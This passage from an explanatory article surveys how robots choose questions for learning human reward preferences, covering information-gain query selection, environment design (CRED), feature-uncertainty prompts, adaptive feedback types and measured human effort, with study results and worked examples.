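Both terms are entropies, measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. The first term is high if the robot can't predict the answer, and the second is high if the person would hesitate even though they know what they want.

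Suppose each mile per hour away from the owner's favourite speed reduces the reward by 1 point, and the owner's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with a β of 1. The table compares the car's first question with one that divides the possibilities less evenly, at 24 mph.

| Question | Car's uncertainty about the answer | Owner's own uncertainty | Information gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.9 or 25.1 mph? | 1.00 bits | 0.993 bits | 0.007 bits |
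| 21 or 27 mph? | 0.97 bits | 0.24 bits | 0.73 bits |

The car learns about 100 times as much from the second question as from the first, because a real owner answering the first would pick the speed closer to their favourite only 55% of the time. If the owner were a perfect judge, the first question would be slightly better.

Many earlier systems, including the version of DemPref in the 15-person study, used a rule called volume removal. This rule favors questions whose possible answers are equally likely, but it doesn't account for the person's own uncertainty. Bıyık and colleagues prove that one of the best possible questions under this rule shows the same trajectory twice. That question is the worst possible one under the information-gain rule, because the answer is unpredictable but reveals nothing about the person's preferences.

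People tested the two rules on three tasks. Fifteen participants answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated robot that tossed objects into baskets, and 12 answered questions about a real robot arm. Each participant answered 15 questions from each rule for each task, in random order, without knowing which rule had produced them. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). In the two simulated tasks, they could also tell the options apart more often with those questions, and they preferred the behaviour the robot learned from them.

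So a question that is easier for the person can also be better for the algorithm, provided the algorithm has a reasonable model of when people find a choice hard. If the car's designer overestimates β, the formula will again tend to select questions whose options are too close.

### When to start and when to stop

Bıyık and colleagues also argue that a robot should collect demonstrations before it asks for comparisons. A demonstration carries the same information whenever the person gives it, but the robot can choose better comparisons after seeing one.

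This argument is sound for a single comparison. With several comparisons, the robot picks each question by looking only one step ahead, which, according to the paper, doesn't guarantee the best sequence. The argument also assumes that the person will give the demonstration in any case.

The robot can also use information gain to decide when to stop asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's expected information and end the session when the best remaining question has a negative value. With a penalty of 0.1 bits per question, the car in the example would ask about 21 and 27 mph but never about 24.9 and 25.1 mph. As the car learns, the best remaining question provides less expected information, and the car stops when that amount falls below 0.1 bits.

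### Changing the scene

Sometimes a robot can't learn much from any question it could ask in its current surroundings. For example, a delivery robot can't learn whether its owner prefers grass to gravel if every route is paved.

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) chooses both the routes to ask about and the environment they cross. The robot draws several quite different sets of reward weights from those still plausible and plans the best route for each. One route might suit a person who hates grass, and another a person who only cares about distance. The robot then calculates the information gain for each pair of routes. An outer search repeats this in different hypothetical environments, for instance with grass in place of asphalt on one street, and keeps the most informative combination of environment and routes. Larian and colleagues had found a similar benefit from choosing the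 environment, but with a simulated teacher.

Twenty-five people tested CRED on two tasks: a robot arm had to carry coffee across a table without passing over electronics, and a delivery robot had to avoid asphalt roads. Each question showed a pair of routes drawn as arrows on a picture, and people answered only six questions per task with each method. Of the two rival methods, one chose from random routes in random environments, and the other slightly varied the best route under the robot's current average guess. The table shows medians.

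| | CRED | Random routes and environments | Variations on the current best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the true reward, table task (1 is perfect) | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Match with the true reward, delivery task | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| "It was easy to choose" (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the lead over random routes in the table task's reward. CRED's questions were probably easier to answer because each route was the best for somebody, so the two routes visibly served different aims.

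To calculate the match with the true reward, Tung and colleagues told participants which preferences to hold. Someone told to avoid asphalt can look for it in the picture, but people with vaguer preferences of their own might find the choices harder. They might also answer differently about a picture of an imagined street than about a robot on a real one. The double search also takes a lot of computing, which matters if the person has to wait for each question.

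### Saying what the robot doesn't know

A robot can also tell the person what it is unsure about. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of someone who demonstrates carrying a cup across a table. The cup stays upright every time, but its distance from a laptop varies widely. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have been too busy keeping the cup upright to think about it.

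The demonstrations can't settle this, just as choices between clips can't separate a weak preference from a strong one that gets little attention.

In Merker and colleagues' method, the robot measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. It compares this with simulated demonstrations in which the feature did or didn't matter, because some features normally vary more than others. A language model helps rule out features that are probably irrelevant to the task. The robot then tells the person which feature it is uncertain about, such as the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations with that in mind. When it fits the reward, it gives the new demonstrations more weight on that feature.

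In simulation, these targeted requests recovered the reward better than random requests or extra unguided demonstrations. People teaching a real robot arm also gave more informative demonstrations when told which feature was unclear than when they got no guidance or only watched the robot. Telling people which feature is unclear changes what they pay attention to, which a better formula for interpreting their old demonstrations can't do.

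### Choosing the form of the question

Most of these methods fix the type of feedback in advance and choose only the content of each question. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) lets the robot choose the type too.

The robot already knows its main task but not which side effects people mind, such as breaking a vase on the way to a goal. It can ask a person to approve an action, choose between two actions, correct an action or demonstrate one. With some of these types of feedback, it can also ask how serious the damage would be. In one task, it can use a record of where the person looked.

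The robot first sorts situations into groups with similar features, such as "vase on carpet" and "vase on hard floor". It asks more questions about the groups where earlier answers showed that its predictions were wrong. To choose the type of question, it considers how much it has learned from each type so far, how likely the person is to respond and how much effort responding would take. It gives a bonus to types it has rarely tried, so that it doesn't abandon a type after one unhelpful answer.

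In four simulated tasks, this method caused about as little damage as the best alternative, or less. The robot's caution sometimes led it to take longer routes. In the vase task, its average cost to reach the goal was 63, compared with 36 for a robot that ignored vases and 54 for one that was given the true penalties from the start.

The best order of feedback types also differed between tasks. The robot learned faster from demonstrated actions followed by corrections when it had to push a box around hazards, but the reverse order worked better in the vase task. A designer would have trouble guessing the order in advance, so there is good reason to let the robot adapt. Corrections alone also worked well with few answers, but they require a person to watch the robot constantly.

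No people took part in these experiments, and the method assumes that any feedback the robot receives is immediate and accurate. A robot that treats every answer as equally reliable can't detect when a person approves actions carelessly but corrects them well.

### Who sets the cost of a question?

A method that weighs information against human effort needs a number for that effort. Anand and Saisubramanian assume that an expert specifies the effort and the probability of a response for each type of feedback, or that the robot learns them from the person beforehand. Bıyık and colleagues suggest that the effort assigned to a question could reflect the time it takes, how clear it is or how many similar ones the person has already answered, but their experiments assign every question the same effort unless they state otherwise. CRED's objective has no term for effort, and Tung and colleagues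 measured workload only after people had answered.

Misjudging how long feedback takes by several seconds can change which kind a robot asks for. Suppose a correction gives the robot 1.2 bits of information and the designer thinks it takes 20 seconds, while an approval gives 0.4 bits and takes 5 seconds. The robot will ask for approvals, which seem to give 0.08 bits per second against 0.06 for corrections. But if people need only 12 seconds to make a correction, corrections give 0.10 bits per second, and the robot should have asked for those instead.

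Koppol, Admoni and Simmons measured some of these burdens in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*. They asked 144 people to give four kinds of feedback on either a simulated lunar lander or photo captions. The four kinds were demonstrating a landing or writing a caption, giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, choosing the better of two options, and marking the best part of a landing or the part of a photo that justified a caption.

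While they did this, they had to press a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink. Slower reactions indicate that the main task takes up more of a person's attention. People also rated their mental effort, frustration and confidence, and how easy each kind of feedback was to use.

Marking the best part of a clip was the most mentally demanding and the least usable in both tasks. Thumbs and demonstrations were the least demanding and the most usable, with comparisons in between. To find the best part, a person has to judge every part, which adds more work than an algorithm designer might expect.

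It is more surprising that demonstrations took little effort, since DemPref's users had found them so difficult. Koppol and colleagues deliberately used the simplest version of each kind of feedback. Their lander had four controls and a caption was one word, while DemPref's users had to steer a seven-jointed arm with a keyboard. Comparisons required people to watch two landings. A designer therefore can't assume that a demonstration will take the same effort on one robot as on another.

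The time a robot takes to generate a question should also count. If the robot takes 45 seconds to generate one, as DemPref did, and a person takes 5 seconds to compare the two short clips, the exchange takes 50 seconds. A robot that instantly picks random pairs could ask ten questions in that time, so a carefully chosen question saves the person time only if the robot learns more from it than from ten random ones.
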